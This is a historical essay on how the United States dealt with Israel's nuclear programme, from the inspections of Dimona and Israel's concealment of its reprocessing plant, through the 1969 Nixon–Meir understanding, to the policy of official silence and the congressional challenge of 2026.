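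The 1966 team tried to account for Dimona's uranium. According to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Preliminary Report of the Visit to Atomic Energy Sites in Israel* (1966), the records showed that Dimona had received 40.96 tonnes, and the inspectors traced 40.98 tonnes through counting, observation and paperwork. They considered deliberate deception possible but unlikely, and allowed a "bare possibility" that Israel had produced about three kilograms of plutonium since the previous visit. They also noted that Israel could run the missing Argentine uranium through the reactor between visits without being caught.

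In February 1967 several Israelis told the American embassy that Dimona had a separation plant, or nearly had one, and that Israel could have a bomb in six to eight weeks. Some of them belonged to a committee of academics who campaigned against an Israeli bomb. In *Nuclear Developments*, Thomas Hughes, the State Department's intelligence chief, doubted the estimate of six to eight weeks but found the claim about the plant plausible. He wanted another inspection without delay.

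American inspectors visited Dimona in April 1967. The *Preliminary Report of the Visit to Atomic Energy Sites in Israel* (1967) stated flatly that there was no reprocessing plant "in existence or under construction" there. About a month later, technicians elsewhere in Israel assembled the country's first devices with plutonium from Dimona. The visits of 1968 and 1969 came too late to prevent this, and Nixon then ended them.

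### How Israel hid the reprocessing plant

The reprocessing plant was six storeys deep and entirely underground. Very few of the people who knew about the French reactor deal also knew about the plant, according to Cohen and Burr. Israel completed it in 1965 and began making weapons-grade plutonium in 1966.

The best evidence of deception is in the inspectors' reports, which record what their hosts told them at the time. In 1965 Pratt said that Dimona's spent fuel would probably go back to France. In 1966 his successor, Joseph Tulipman, said there were no plans for reprocessing at the site. In 1967 Tulipman and Amos De-Shalit, the physicist hosting the team, denied that any French company was designing a plant for Israel. But Israel never sent its spent fuel to France, and Cohen and Burr write that it reprocessed the reactor's fuel about every six months.

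The reactor's operating records were almost certainly false as well. They showed that it had produced 739 megawatt-days of heat in the year from March 1965. At about a gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, that is roughly three-quarters of a kilogram. By April 1967 the inspectors estimated that Dimona's fuel contained about 11 kilograms of plutonium, and all of that fuel was still in the reactor or its storage pool. A month later, Israel's first two or three devices would have needed about 8 to 12 kilograms of separated plutonium. If it came from Dimona, Israel must have run the reactor harder than the records showed, on uranium that the inspectors never counted. The Argentine yellowcake is the most likely source of that uranium. No published document confirms this, but the figures are hard to explain otherwise.

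Cohen and Burr also write that Dimona's staff spent weeks preparing for each visit and camouflaged other parts of the site. The two historians were writing decades later, so their account is weaker evidence than the inspectors' notes, but the long notice Israel had makes it easy to believe. In 1964 the hosts showed the Americans an empty space, about 50 feet square, that they had set aside for a small pilot reprocessing plant. The National Security Archive leaves open whether this space was a decoy.

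In the most famous story, Israel built a false control room with dummy panels and instruments showing invented readings. The story comes from the American journalist Seymour Hersh's *The Samson Option* (1991), which relies heavily on interviews given long after the events. Inspectors fooled by the room could not have reported it as fake, so their reports are little help in testing the story. Israel did have to conceal how hard the reactor was running, but it could have done that with forged logbooks alone. Hersh's broader claim, that Israel ran a large deception operation around the visits, has much better support.

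### Why the visits failed

American officials knew roughly what a serious inspection needed, and between 1963 and 1967 they asked Israel for most of it.

| What the Americans asked for | What Israel allowed |
|---|---|
| A first visit in summer 1963, before the reactor started | A visit in January 1964, after it had started |
| A visit every six months | About one a year |
| At least two days on site | One day |
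| Full access to buildings and records | Records, but in 1965 not every building |
| Independent measurements and samples | No instruments, photographs or samples |
| A chance to witness spent fuel leaving for France | Promises to discuss it |

Israel chose the dates, and from 1964 to 1967 every visit to Dimona fell on a Saturday, the Jewish sabbath. Few employees were at work, which left fewer people for the hosts to brief and the inspectors to talk to. Eshkol fixed the date of the 1965 visit nearly eight weeks ahead. After the 1966 visit leaked, JTA's *U.S. Experts Find Israel Reactor Is Not Producing Atomic Weapons* described the findings as tentative because one inspection a year was inconclusive.

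The ban on sampling probably mattered most. In 1967 the inspectors asked to take smears, wiping surfaces to collect particles too small to see. Handling plutonium tends to leave such particles on people's clothes and in the rooms they use. De-Shalit consulted someone and refused, saying the original agreement on the visits ruled out sampling. Without samples, the inspectors could only look for a plant in the rooms their hosts let them enter.

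Israel could easily refuse these requests because no treaty obliged it to accept them. The only penalty available to Washington was Kennedy's threat to withdraw support, which no president was likely to carry out over such small refusals. The AEC had also declined to send its regular safeguards inspectors, in case other governments came to regard them as spies. Algie Wells, an AEC official, warned in 1963 that visits without proper accounting "would not provide assurance" that Dimona's materials were not for military use.

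The 1966 inspectors had doubts about the arrangement and predicted that the visits would end in bitterness on both sides. Israel rejected IAEA safeguards because it believed Egypt would get hold of the files. De-Shalit suggested inspection by a group with no Arab members, such as Euratom, the European atomic energy body. The inspectors urged Washington to pursue this, though they were unsure whether he spoke for his government.

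The inspectors received intelligence unevenly. Before the 1965 visit, the State Department briefed the team on reports that Israel had secretly expanded Dimona and bought Argentine uranium. Cohen and Burr could not establish whether the 1967 team knew about the embassy's informants. That team had at least one good lead, because it asked about Saint-Gobain, the French company that later accounts identify as the builder of the underground plant, but it had no way to check the denial it received.

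Officials had also failed to put together what they knew. In January 1965 the inspectors happened to stay at the same Beersheba hotel as Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, which alarmed their hosts. Within days Kissinger told the American embassy he was convinced that Israel had begun building nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, the inspectors were reporting that Dimona was short of money and direction. Like the analysts, they assumed that Israel had not yet decided to build a reprocessing plant and would need a year or two to build one after deciding, so they looked for signs of a future plant rather than an existing one.

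There are signs that some officials preferred not to know. The State Department used the 40-minute tour of 1962 to reassure other governments, and in 1964 it gave way on inspection terms it had itself called for. In March 1967 Barbour welcomed his colleagues' caution about the embassy's informants and wrote that he doubted Dimona was running "at full blast", according to diplomatic records reproduced by the Jewish Virtual Library. Robert Webber, the embassy's science attaché, was more suspicious and told Washington that the inspectors were badly underrating Dimona's military potential. No document shows that anyone suppressed a finding. It seems more likely that officials accepted comforting reports too easily, since a worse finding would have forced them to confront Israel.

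### Did the visits slow Israel down?

The visits arguably constrained Israel even though the inspectors found no weapons programme. Israel had to work to conceal its activities, and it renewed its promise of peaceful use every time a team came. An open weapons programme or a nuclear test would have publicly broken that promise to the country whose support Israel most needed. This may have helped push Israel towards opacity.

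Little evidence suggests that the visits delayed the bomb. In May 1963, before they became regular, American analysts predicted that Israel could probably explode a device in 1966 and have a weapon that aircraft could carry in 1967 or 1968. The devices Israel had in 1967 fit that forecast. The National Security Archive concludes that the inspections had little deterrent effect. Twice-yearly visits with sampling might have had more effect, but Israel never accepted them.

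The visits may have done more to calm Egypt. John Badeau, the American ambassador in Cairo, told Kennedy in July 1963 that assurances about the reactor had helped to calm Nasser, who had talked of attacking it. But after news of the 1965 visit leaked, Nasser again spoke of destroying Israel's nuclear capability, which the Israelis blamed on the leak. Any calm also depended on Egypt believing American assurances about Dimona that were wrong.

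## What did Nixon and Meir agree in 1969?

In the autumn of 1968 Israel wanted to buy 50 F-4 Phantom jets, and the United States wanted Israel to sign the new NPT. Officials in President Johnson's administration saw the sale as their last good chance to get that signature. Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defense, negotiated with Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's ambassador in Washington, who had commanded its army in the 1967 war.

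On 29 October Warnke proposed stiff terms to Defense Secretary Clark Clifford: Israel would not make or acquire nuclear weapons or strategic missiles without American knowledge or consent, would open specified sites to inspection twice a year, and would sign and ratify the NPT. "Strategic" missiles meant those that could reach Arab capitals. Israel was already developing one, the Jericho, from a French design. When Warnke handed over a draft agreement on 5 November, Rabin read its demands back to him as conditions of the sale, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that day. Warnke said he would rather call them "understandings".

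Rabin returned three days later with his government's refusal. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 8 November records him saying that Israel had not come to "mortgage the sovereignty of the State of Israel". He also objected to the word "inspect", because Americans went to Dimona as guests. Warnke offered to write "visit" instead, but he wanted visits to missile sites too. He reminded Rabin that the sales contract let the United States cancel in "unusual and compelling circumstances", and said that Israeli nuclear and missile programmes would qualify. Israeli representatives then appealed to the White House, and within days Clifford told Warnke to drop the draft.

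### The dispute over "introduce"

Israel had promised not to be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East, and on 12 November Warnke tried to find out what the promise covered. Rabin argued that an untested device was not a usable weapon, so a country introduced nuclear weapons only when it had tested them and made their existence public. Warnke replied that the United States had not tested the Hiroshima bomb before dropping it. He thought a country that physically possessed nuclear weapons had introduced them.

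The National Security Archive's *The Battle over the NPT* describes how the two men exchanged letters so that neither government had to endorse the other's definition. Rabin's letter repeated the old pledge and promised not to use American aircraft to carry nuclear weapons. Warnke replied, in a letter excerpted in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, that "physical possession and control of nuclear arms" would count as introducing them and that a breach of Israel's pledge would be grounds for cancelling the sale. Rabin telephoned because he worried that the letter implied Israeli agreement, and Warnke changed its last sentence. The next administration therefore inherited a written right to withhold the jets, but that right depended on a definition that Israel had rejected.

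Warnke told Avner Cohen many years later that Rabin's definition had made him realise Israel already had the bomb (Cohen and Burr, 2006, *Israel crosses the threshold*). But in February 1969 he wrote only that Israel might have nuclear weapons or be very close to having them, and he still thought American pressure could stop the programme. According to the National Security Archive, the CIA had told Johnson in the summer of 1968 that Israel had crossed the nuclear threshold, but Warnke and Secretary of State Dean Rusk did not know this while they were bargaining to prevent it.

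### NSSM 40: the options for Nixon

Richard Nixon took office in January 1969. On 5 February, his White House told the US government that he would ratify the NPT but forbade any plan to press other countries to sign it. *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (National Security Archive, 2006) includes the order.

Ten days later Warnke, who had stayed on temporarily, wrote to the new defense secretary, Melvin Laird. *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969* (Burr and Cohen, 2014) identifies this memorandum as an important cause of the debate that followed. Warnke called Israel's programme the "single most dangerous phenomenon" in the region and asked for a sustained effort to halt it, beginning with an approach from the president. Laird agreed and pressed the rest of the government to act. Joseph Sisco, the State Department's senior official for the Middle East, shared their alarm but doubted that pressure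 would work. He thought serious pressure would have to be public and cause a political storm at home, while half-measures would achieve nothing.

On 11 April Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ordered a secret study of Israel's nuclear program, National Security Study Memorandum 40 (NSSM 40). He left out the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which was responsible for proliferation, and the Atomic Energy Commission, whose scientists visited Dimona. He asked for options for several situations, including one close to what Nixon later chose to accept, in which the United States knew that Israel had completed a nuclear device and the Arabs did not.

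The State and Defense departments finished the study at the end of May. The government later declassified it with *Israel's Nuclear Program* (1969), a memorandum by Elliot Richardson, the second-ranking official at the State Department. Both departments wanted Israel to sign the NPT and promise not to produce nuclear weapons. They disagreed about whether to threaten to withhold the Phantom jets that Israel was due to start receiving in September.

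Defense officials wanted to make the threat. They put the chance of getting Israeli assurances without a public confrontation at about 75 per cent. They reasoned that Israel's generals would not give up a reliable supply of American conventional arms for nuclear missiles, and that Israel would find it hard to argue in public that it should have both. They also wanted Israel to stop producing missiles and to allow inspections to check that it was keeping its word. They conceded that no promise would restrain Israel for ever, but thought that breaking one would at least have political consequences.

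The State Department feared that threatening to withhold jets would backfire. If Israel could not count on conventional arms, it would have more reason to rely on nuclear ones. The United States might also need its leverage to make Israel accept a peace settlement that American and Soviet diplomats were discussing. The department preferred to start with persuasion and keep tougher measures in reserve. It would also have let Israel sign the NPT on the tacit understanding that Israel could keep the option of building a bomb, as long as it did not complete one. Officials in the department's political-military bureau disagreed about the jets. They thought Israel would pay little attention unless Washington warned it at the outset that deliveries were at risk.

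Kissinger chaired the group of senior officials who considered the study. At its meeting on 26 June, the CIA's representative said that Israel had 11 missiles and would have 25 to 30 by the end of 1970, ten of them reportedly with nuclear warheads. David Packard, the deputy defense secretary, was among the strongest advocates of pressure on Israel, but even he said the United States could tolerate a secret Israeli research programme if Israel signed the NPT and promised not to deploy weapons. The group thought it unrealistic to demand that Israel give up its programme altogether.

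Under the resulting plan, Packard and Richardson would summon Rabin at least twice. They would not use the jets as a threat at first. If he stonewalled, they would tell him that his silence put future American arms supplies in doubt. Packard wrote that Richardson, Kissinger and the CIA director, Richard Helms, supported this plan. On 14 July he warned Laird that failing to press Israel "would involve us in a conspiracy with Israel". Two days later Kissinger told Richardson by telephone that Nixon was "leery" of using the Phantoms.

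### Kissinger's fallback

In a memorandum dated 19 July, Kissinger told Nixon that the United States would ideally stop Israel from possessing nuclear weapons, and could withhold the jets to try to achieve this. But withholding them would unleash "enormous political pressure" at home, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nixon White House opposed Israeli nuclear efforts*. It would also force the White House to explain its decision and so disclose what it knew about the Israeli programme.

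In *Memorandum from Henry Kissinger to President Nixon, 'Israeli Nuclear Program'*, Kissinger (1969) therefore described a more modest aim. He argued that the United States could not control Israel's programme and might not want to try, and that Israel might already have weapons. But Washington could perhaps "persuade them to keep what they have secret". He thought this would be enough to protect American interests, because the international repercussions would begin only when the weapons became public knowledge.

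He also gave the arguments against this aim. Delivering the Phantoms while ignoring what Israel had would make the United States complicit, and this would be hard to defend when it claimed to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons. Israel could also let the world know about its arsenal "indirectly but unmistakably" without breaking any promise, which is a good description of how opacity has worked since.

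When the memorandum first became public, historians could not tell whether Nixon had seen it. Source notes in the State Department's *The Rogers Plan*, part of its official documentary history, show that Kissinger sent Nixon the memorandum for action and that Nixon approved it. But he was approving guidance for the approach to Rabin, so his approval does not prove he had already settled on secrecy as the goal.

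Richardson and Packard met Rabin on 29 July. Richardson read out a stern statement and asked him whether Israel would sign the NPT, whether non-introduction meant non-possession, and whether Israel would refrain from producing or deploying the Jericho. They hinted at pressure only by refusing to deliver the first Phantoms a month early. Rabin answered none of the questions. In late August he said that the subject was difficult for his government so close to an election, and that Prime Minister Golda Meir would take it up with Nixon.

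### The meeting on 26 September

The State Department warned in its briefing papers for Meir's visit that Israel "might very well now have a nuclear bomb". Secretary of State William Rogers still advised Nixon to ask her to sign the NPT, halt missile deployment and promise that Israel would not possess nuclear weapons. Nobody knows whether Nixon did so, because he and Meir met alone in the Oval Office while Kissinger met separately with Rogers and Rabin.

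Nixon later told Ambassador Barbour that he had dictated a record of the conversation. Barbour and Sisco asked for it, and a member of Kissinger's staff supported them, arguing that the people carrying out the president's policy should know what it was. Kissinger wrote "have never seen" on the request. Burr and Cohen have found no record of the agreement in either country's national archives. Meir refused to quote Nixon for the rest of her life, and Rabin wrote in his memoirs that the understandings were informal and that nobody recorded them.

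The best evidence of what Nixon said is a memorandum that Kissinger sent him on 7 October. Kissinger wrote that Nixon had told Meir his main concern was that Israel "make no visible introduction of nuclear weapons or undertake a nuclear test program". Kissinger was not at the meeting, but Nixon, the only American who was, could have corrected him. By asking only that Israel avoid a "visible" introduction, Nixon had in effect accepted Rabin's definition.

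Cohen and Burr think Meir probably admitted to Nixon, openly or by implication, that Israel could make nuclear weapons. She had believed since the early 1960s that Israel should tell the Americans the truth. Nixon said on television in 1992 that he had known for certain that Israel had the bomb, but he would not name his source, which could have been the CIA rather than Meir.

### How the pressure ended

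Rabin gave Kissinger informal answers to Richardson's questions soon after Meir left. He said Israel would not become a "nuclear power", would not deploy strategic missiles until at least 1972, and would leave the decision on the NPT to the government formed after the election. Kissinger asked how a country could become a nuclear power without possessing nuclear weapons. Rabin said only that the Israelis preferred their own wording.

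In his formal reply on 15 October, Rabin defined introduction as "the transformation from a non-nuclear weapon country into a nuclear weapon country", and pointed out that this followed the language of the NPT. But the treaty counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1967, so on a literal reading Israel could never become one, even if it built bombs.

Richardson told Nixon that the answer was "not directly responsive". Kissinger nevertheless advised Nixon to treat it as a private promise to keep the NPT's central obligation, not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, although Rabin had not promised this. His reason appears in his memorandum of 6 November, where he wrote that the Israeli assurances would provide "a rationale for standing down".

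The NPT question took a little longer. In October Nixon approved a message asking Meir to make "a vigorous personal effort" to persuade her cabinet to sign. As late as January 1970, Sisco and General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, still wanted to press Israel on the treaty. On 23 February Rabin went to see Kissinger alone and told him that, in light of what Nixon and Meir had said in September, Israel had "no intention to sign the NPT". Rabin also asked him to promise that Washington would not link the treaty to arms sales. Kissinger said only that he would tell the president.

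Rabin's message is strong evidence that the Israelis believed Nixon had dropped the demand that they sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It is weaker evidence that Nixon had told them so, since he asked Israel to sign in his October message. He may have sent that message only for the record, and no published document shows the White House challenging Rabin's account.

The American visits to Dimona also ended quietly. In July 1969 the last team reported that it could not examine the site fully because Israel had restricted the tour. The scientists also blamed Washington, which they thought was "not prepared to support a real 'inspection' effort". Barbour asked Meir for another visit, without success. The White House later decided to stop the visits but did not tell the officials who arranged them. In June 1970 Robert Munn, who worked on Israel at the State Department, was still trying to schedule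 the next one. Laird recalled that Kissinger kept the proposal from the senior review group because he feared being "outvoted".

### The terms

Nobody has found a text of the 1969 understanding, so historians have to infer its terms from these later exchanges and from what the two governments did.

| Subject | Israel's commitment | What the United States did | What they left open |
|---|---|---|---|
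| Nuclear weapons | No test and no declaration | Stopped asking for non-possession | How many weapons Israel could build |
| NPT | None | Stopped pressing Israel to sign | Whether Israel might sign one day |
| Jericho missiles | No operational deployment for at least three years | Accepted this, but asked for talks in 1971 or before any deployment | What would happen after 1972 |
| Dimona | None | Ended its visits | How Washington would follow the programme |
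| Phantom jets | Not to use them to carry nuclear weapons | Delivered them without further nuclear conditions | How anyone would check |

The missile commitment required little of Israel. Rabin attributed the delay to a French arms embargo "and other factors", so Israel could not have avoided part of the delay.

The two leaders also left no agreed account of how long the understanding would last, what would count as breaking it, or whether it bound their successors, so later Israeli governments wanted new U.S. presidents to reaffirm it.

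### Why did Nixon accept an Israeli bomb?

Nixon may have been too late to keep Israel from getting nuclear weapons, but that explains the terms he accepted better than his reluctance to use the jets as leverage. If Israel already had nuclear weapons, Meir could promise non-possession only by disarming or lying. But Nixon had turned against using the jets by mid-July, when Pentagon officials still believed they could stop production. Even if Israel had a few bombs, American pressure might have limited how many more it built, or kept it from putting them on missiles.

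Nixon may also have seen an Israeli bomb as harmless, or even useful, in the Cold War. He and Kissinger distinguished between friends and enemies on proliferation, and the National Security Archive's *Don't Like That Israel Has the Bomb?* suggests that Nixon may have given some Israelis personal assurances before he became president. But the NSSM 40 study predicted that a nuclear Israel would damage the American position in the Cold War, make Arab states more dependent on the Soviet Union and raise the risk of a superpower confrontation. Kissinger worried that public knowledge of the weapons could lead Moscow to supply nuclear arms to Arab countries. That concern explains why he wanted secrecy, but it gave him no obvious reason to want Israel to have the bomb.

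There is better evidence that domestic politics influenced Nixon. Both Kissinger and Sisco warned that a public fight with Israel would damage him politically at home. Ynet reports that American officials also expected Meir to argue that withholding the Phantoms would hurt her party in the coming election. Still, in March 1970 Nixon's administration put off an Israeli request for more Phantoms while it pursued diplomacy with Egypt and the Soviet Union, so he was evidently willing to take some criticism for a goal he cared about.

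Nixon does not seem to have cared much about the NPT. He ordered officials not to press other countries to sign it two months before NSSM 40, and before Laird had made Israel an urgent issue. Morton Halperin, who worked for Kissinger at the time, remembered lobbying him to support the treaty. Kissinger replied that any country with serious security problems would try to get the bomb and that the United States should not interfere. Halperin recalled this in 2006, but it fits Nixon's order from the time. Nixon did ratify the treaty and ask Meir to consider it, but neither step required him to confront Israel.

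Doubt about the NPT and the political damage from a fight were probably enough to make Nixon decide in July against using the jets as leverage. By September, the intelligence also made a fight look futile. No known document gives Nixon's own reasons, so this is an inference from his advisers' papers and the order of events.

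## How have allies kept up the silence since 1969?

The 1969 understanding ended American pressure on Israel, but Congress and journalists could still ask American officials whether Israel had the bomb, and in 1975 a congressman asked the State Department. American intelligence agencies had concluded in a joint estimate the year before that Israel had already produced nuclear weapons, and the CIA was willing to acknowledge that belief. State Department officials wanted to give a much vaguer answer, warning in a memorandum that a plain one, if it leaked, "would have the effect of fact" and cause political trouble in the Middle East and among allies. Cohen and Burr, who published the memorandum, write that the department refused to tell Congress it was certain that Israel had the bomb.

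Officials have given similar non-answers since. In February 2009 a reporter asked President Barack Obama whether he knew of any Middle Eastern country with nuclear weapons, and Obama said he did not want to "speculate". In March 2026 Representative Joaquin Castro, a Texas Democrat, asked the State Department's top arms control official, Thomas DiNanno, to describe Israel's capability. "I can't comment on that specific question," DiNanno replied, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Some House Democrats press Trump to break silence on Israel's nuclear arsenal* (2026).

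Robert Gates, a former CIA director, made the best-known lapse at his confirmation hearing for defense secretary in December 2006. He explained that Iran might want a bomb because it had nuclear powers around it, including "the Israelis to the west". The Senate confirmed him the next day, and the government continued to decline to comment.

### The rule against speaking

American officials also risk their jobs if they speak. The Energy Department, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, has a classification bulletin on the subject, WNP-136, whose title refers only to "the Potential for an Israeli Nuclear Capability". Grant Smith, who runs IRmep, a Washington group critical of American aid to Israel, requested the bulletin in February 2015. The department sent him a redacted copy that August, citing exemptions for classified information and law-enforcement methods, according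 to its later decision on his appeal, Department of Energy (2017).

The fullest public description of the penalties comes from a 2024 opinion article in The Washington Post, co-written by Richard Lawless, a former CIA officer and senior Pentagon official. The article describes a White House regulation, which the government had not released, that threatens current and former employees with discipline, including dismissal, if they publicly acknowledge Israel's weapons. Victor Gilinsky, a former nuclear regulator, and Leonard Weiss write more cautiously, in a passage quoted by Common Dreams, that a secret bulletin "allegedly" enforces the policy.

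The rule's age is also unclear. The Washington Post article places it in the 1990s, while IRmep (2016) dates the Energy Department's bulletin to 2012. Both may be right, because the article treats the bulletin as describing an existing regulation.

The rule mainly keeps the best-informed people out of the discussion. Officials who have read the intelligence cannot publicly confirm or correct estimates of how many warheads Israel has. The rule does little to keep the arsenal secret, since scholars, journalists and anyone else outside government can write about it.

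### The presidents' letters

After the 1991 Gulf War, Israel's leaders felt that an unwritten understanding with Nixon was no longer enough, and they eventually persuaded President Bill Clinton to put assurances in a letter. *How Trump and Three Other U.S. Presidents Protected Israel's Worst-Kept Secret* (Entous, 2018), a New Yorker investigation, revealed the letter and its successors. Former officials told Entous that Clinton's staff drafted the first version as part of the arrangements for Israel to join the 1998 Wye River talks with the Palestinians. According to a summary in Israel Hayom (2018), Clinton promised in the letter that no future American arms-control initiative would weaken Israel's deterrent.

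George W. Bush and Barack Obama also signed letters. An Israeli delegation visited the White House on 13 February 2017, less than a month after Donald Trump took office, and Trump signed a letter later that year.

Israeli leaders read the letters as a promise not to press Israel to give up its weapons while it faces existential threats. The Forward's *Revealed* reports that American officials say the wording is less explicit and does not bind the United States. Nobody has published any of the letters, so outsiders cannot tell which reading is closer to the text. Most of what the public knows about them comes from Entous's interviews. The Washington Post article says that Israel demanded such a commitment from Clinton and every later president, which would include Joe Biden. Entous's investigation appeared in 2018, so it cannot show whether Biden gave one.

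A letter is useful to Israel even if it has no legal force. The 1969 understanding left open whether it bound Nixon's successors, but a new president who signs a letter at least commits himself. Asking early also lets Israel get that commitment before the president's officials have had much time to review the policy, as Nixon's officials did in 1969.

### Israel's military censor

Israel itself censors reporting on nuclear matters under emergency regulations that British authorities issued in Palestine in 1945 and Israel kept after independence. The chief censor, a military officer, can stop publications, and journalists must submit articles on a list of security subjects, including nuclear matters, before they publish. In 1989 Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the censor could ban an article only if it was nearly certain to cause real harm to national security.

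Ynet's *How US presidents promised not to pressure Israel* got around the censor in the usual way, by attributing the New Yorker's findings to "foreign reports" and calling the arsenal "alleged". This convention works more easily because Washington is silent. Israeli journalists cite foreign scholars, reporters and former officials, all of whom an Israeli government can dismiss as speculating, but it would find it much harder to dismiss the American secretary of state.

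### Would acknowledgement cut off American aid?

American law provides another argument for silence. The Symington and Glenn amendments, passed in the 1970s, end aid to countries that make certain nuclear transfers or test a weapon. Openly acknowledging the nuclear program could therefore put at risk the roughly $3.8 billion in American aid that Israel receives each year.

The Symington amendment, in the U.S. Code, deals with uranium enrichment. The Glenn amendment, in the Code's *Nuclear reprocessing transfers, illegal exports for nuclear explosive devices*, has a longer list of triggers. Before either amendment takes effect, the president must determine that a country has done something it covers.

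| Act that triggers a cut-off | Applies from | How aid can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Symington: supplying or receiving enrichment technology, unless it is under multilateral management and the recipient has safeguards on all its nuclear sites | 4 August 1977 | The president certifies that a cut-off would seriously damage vital American interests, and that the country has given reliable assurances it will not acquire or develop nuclear weapons |
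| Glenn: supplying or receiving reprocessing technology | 4 August 1977 | The president certifies that a cut-off would seriously harm non-proliferation aims or endanger American security |
| Glenn: illegally exporting material from the United States for use in a nuclear device | 8 August 1985 | Same as for reprocessing |
| Glenn: passing on, or seeking and receiving, important weapon designs or components | Mid-1994 | The president certifies serious damage to vital American interests |
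| Glenn: receiving or testing a nuclear device, or giving one to a state without them | Mid-1994 | The president can delay for 30 days of a congressional session, after which Congress must authorise a waiver |

The Glenn amendment uses the NPT's definition of "non-nuclear-weapon state", so Israel would remain one in American law even if Washington acknowledged its arsenal. An Israeli test would therefore bring the harshest penalties. The president would have to end military aid and arms sales, and could not waive the penalties without a vote in Congress. These penalties give Israel another strong reason to keep its 1969 commitment not to test.

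Some writers believe that acknowledgement alone would have the same result. Brian McDonald argued in a Times of Israel blog post in June 2026 that a formal American finding that Israel has nuclear weapons would automatically trigger both amendments. Some of Israel's opponents go further and think the aid is already illegal. IRmep made that case in its lawsuit and accused federal agencies of suppressing discussion of the programme to evade the law. According to the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Could Israel's "Illegal" Nukes Trigger Cutoff of Aid?*, a campaign group told the Biden administration that the president had "no lawful discretion" to send Israel military aid, on the grounds that Israel has nuclear weapons and has tested them.

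Under the text of the amendments, a president could acknowledge the arsenal without having to end aid, because possessing nuclear weapons is not one of the conditions that require a cutoff. Most of the known history also predates the periods the amendments cover. France supplied the reprocessing plant at Dimona, and Israel finished it in 1965, 12 years before the Glenn amendment's start date for reprocessing. The clause on illegal exports covers only exports from August 1985 onward, which excludes the smuggling case cited by the campaign group, involving some 800 American-made switches that can trigger a nuclear weapon. Prosecutors had charged the exporter, Richard Smyth, that May. The current clause on tests would not apply to the 1979 flash over the South Atlantic, whoever caused it.

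Acknowledgement could still cause legal trouble indirectly. If officials described the programme in detail, they might reveal that Israel had imported enrichment technology or weapon components after the relevant dates, which would make it harder for the president to avoid making a determination. He would also have difficulty using the Symington waiver, because he would have to certify reliable assurances that Israel would not acquire nuclear weapons after acknowledging that it already had them.

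Congress could solve this problem by allowing exemptions and waivers, as it did for India and Pakistan. Both countries came under the Glenn sanctions after testing nuclear weapons in May 1998. Congress exempted American credit for food purchases that July, and in October 1999 it let the president waive the remaining sanctions, though for some of them he had to certify that keeping them was against the national interest. The amendments are therefore a poor reason to refuse to say that Israel has nuclear weapons, though a somewhat better reason not to discuss where it got the parts.

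### Germany's submarines

Germany has kept quiet about a different part of the arsenal. It builds Israel's Dolphin-class submarines, which outside analysts suspect can launch nuclear-armed cruise missiles. Submarines are hard to find at sea, so they could strike back even if an enemy destroyed Israel's airfields and missile bases.

Germany's funding of submarines for Israel dates from the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired missiles at Israel and the German government was embarrassed that German companies had helped Iraq's weapons programmes. Germany paid for the first two submarines and half of the third, and later paid about a third of the cost of three more.

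The German government says it delivers the submarines unarmed and does not speculate about what Israel later puts on them. Its spokesman, Steffen Seibert, repeated this in June 2012, after the magazine Der Spiegel reported that Israel was arming them with nuclear missiles. Two former senior defence ministry officials, Lothar Rühl and Hans Rühle, told the magazine they had always assumed that Israel would do so. German officials can maintain their position more easily than American officials can maintain theirs, because they can say that the weapons are not part of the sale and so do not have to withhold an assessment of Israel's arsenal. The NPT does not require them to ask how Israel will arm the submarines, since it restricts nuclear weapons and materials but not the vessels that might carry them.

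The deliveries have continued, with the latest reported in September 2026. By November Israel was operating six Dolphins, according to The National, which wrote that they "may" have nuclear capabilities. During the 2026 war with Iran, one of them surfaced off the Israeli coast. The army reportedly called this routine and cleared a photograph for publication. The submarines have also sailed through the Suez Canal, probably as a signal to Iran. Israel can show off the submarines without mentioning their weapons, and Germany does not undermine that message because it refuses to speculate.

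### The challenge of 2026

The war with Iran made American silence harder to defend. The United States and Israel began the war together on 28 February, and in March Iranian missiles hit the towns of Dimona and Arad, near the reactor. American officials told the Washington Post, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that they worried about what might lead Israel to use a nuclear weapon. They had "frequently" discussed whether Israel might use one if missiles overwhelmed its air defences and killed very large numbers of civilians. The officials spoke anonymously, so it is hard to know how many others in the government shared their concern.

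Thirty House Democrats led by Joaquin Castro wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio on 4 May (Office of Rep. Joaquin Castro, 2026). They argued that Congress could not oversee the war without knowing the nuclear risks, and that American efforts to limit the nuclear programmes of Iran and Saudi Arabia made little sense while Washington ignored Israel's. They pointed out that the United States openly acknowledges the nuclear weapons of seven other countries, including North Korea.

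The lawmakers asked 11 questions in the letter, including what weapons Israel has, whether Dimona makes plutonium, and whether Israel had told Washington its red lines or promised not to use nuclear weapons in the war. They also asked what had prevented DiNanno from answering in March and who had issued the restriction, and they wanted the administration to rescind any such restriction. They offered to pass legislation, as Congress had for India, if disclosure raised problems under non-proliferation law. They asked for a reply by 18 May.

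*Democratic Lawmakers Challenge U.S. Policy on Israeli Nuclear Weapons* (Rostampour, 2026), an Arms Control Association brief, describes the letter as a rare congressional challenge to the policy. The signatories included Don Beyer and John Garamendi, who lead the congressional working group on nuclear weapons. Individual members had raised the arsenal in earlier years, as Mondoweiss' *There is a long history of members of Congress calling out Israel's* (2026) points out, so Avner Cohen's statement that people "did not dare" do this before is a little too strong. One of those members, James McGovern, referred to Israel as a nuclear-armed country in 2019 and signed the 2026 letter. The letter differed from these earlier efforts because 30 members acted together and demanded an official answer.

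The letter also reflected a wider change among Democrats. In April a record 40 Democratic senators had voted to block weapons transfers to Israel. The Pew Research Center found that 80 per cent of Democrats viewed Israel unfavourably, up from 53 per cent in 2022. Jeremy Shapiro, a former Obama administration official, said these Democrats wanted Israel held to the same standards as other countries, including on nuclear weapons.

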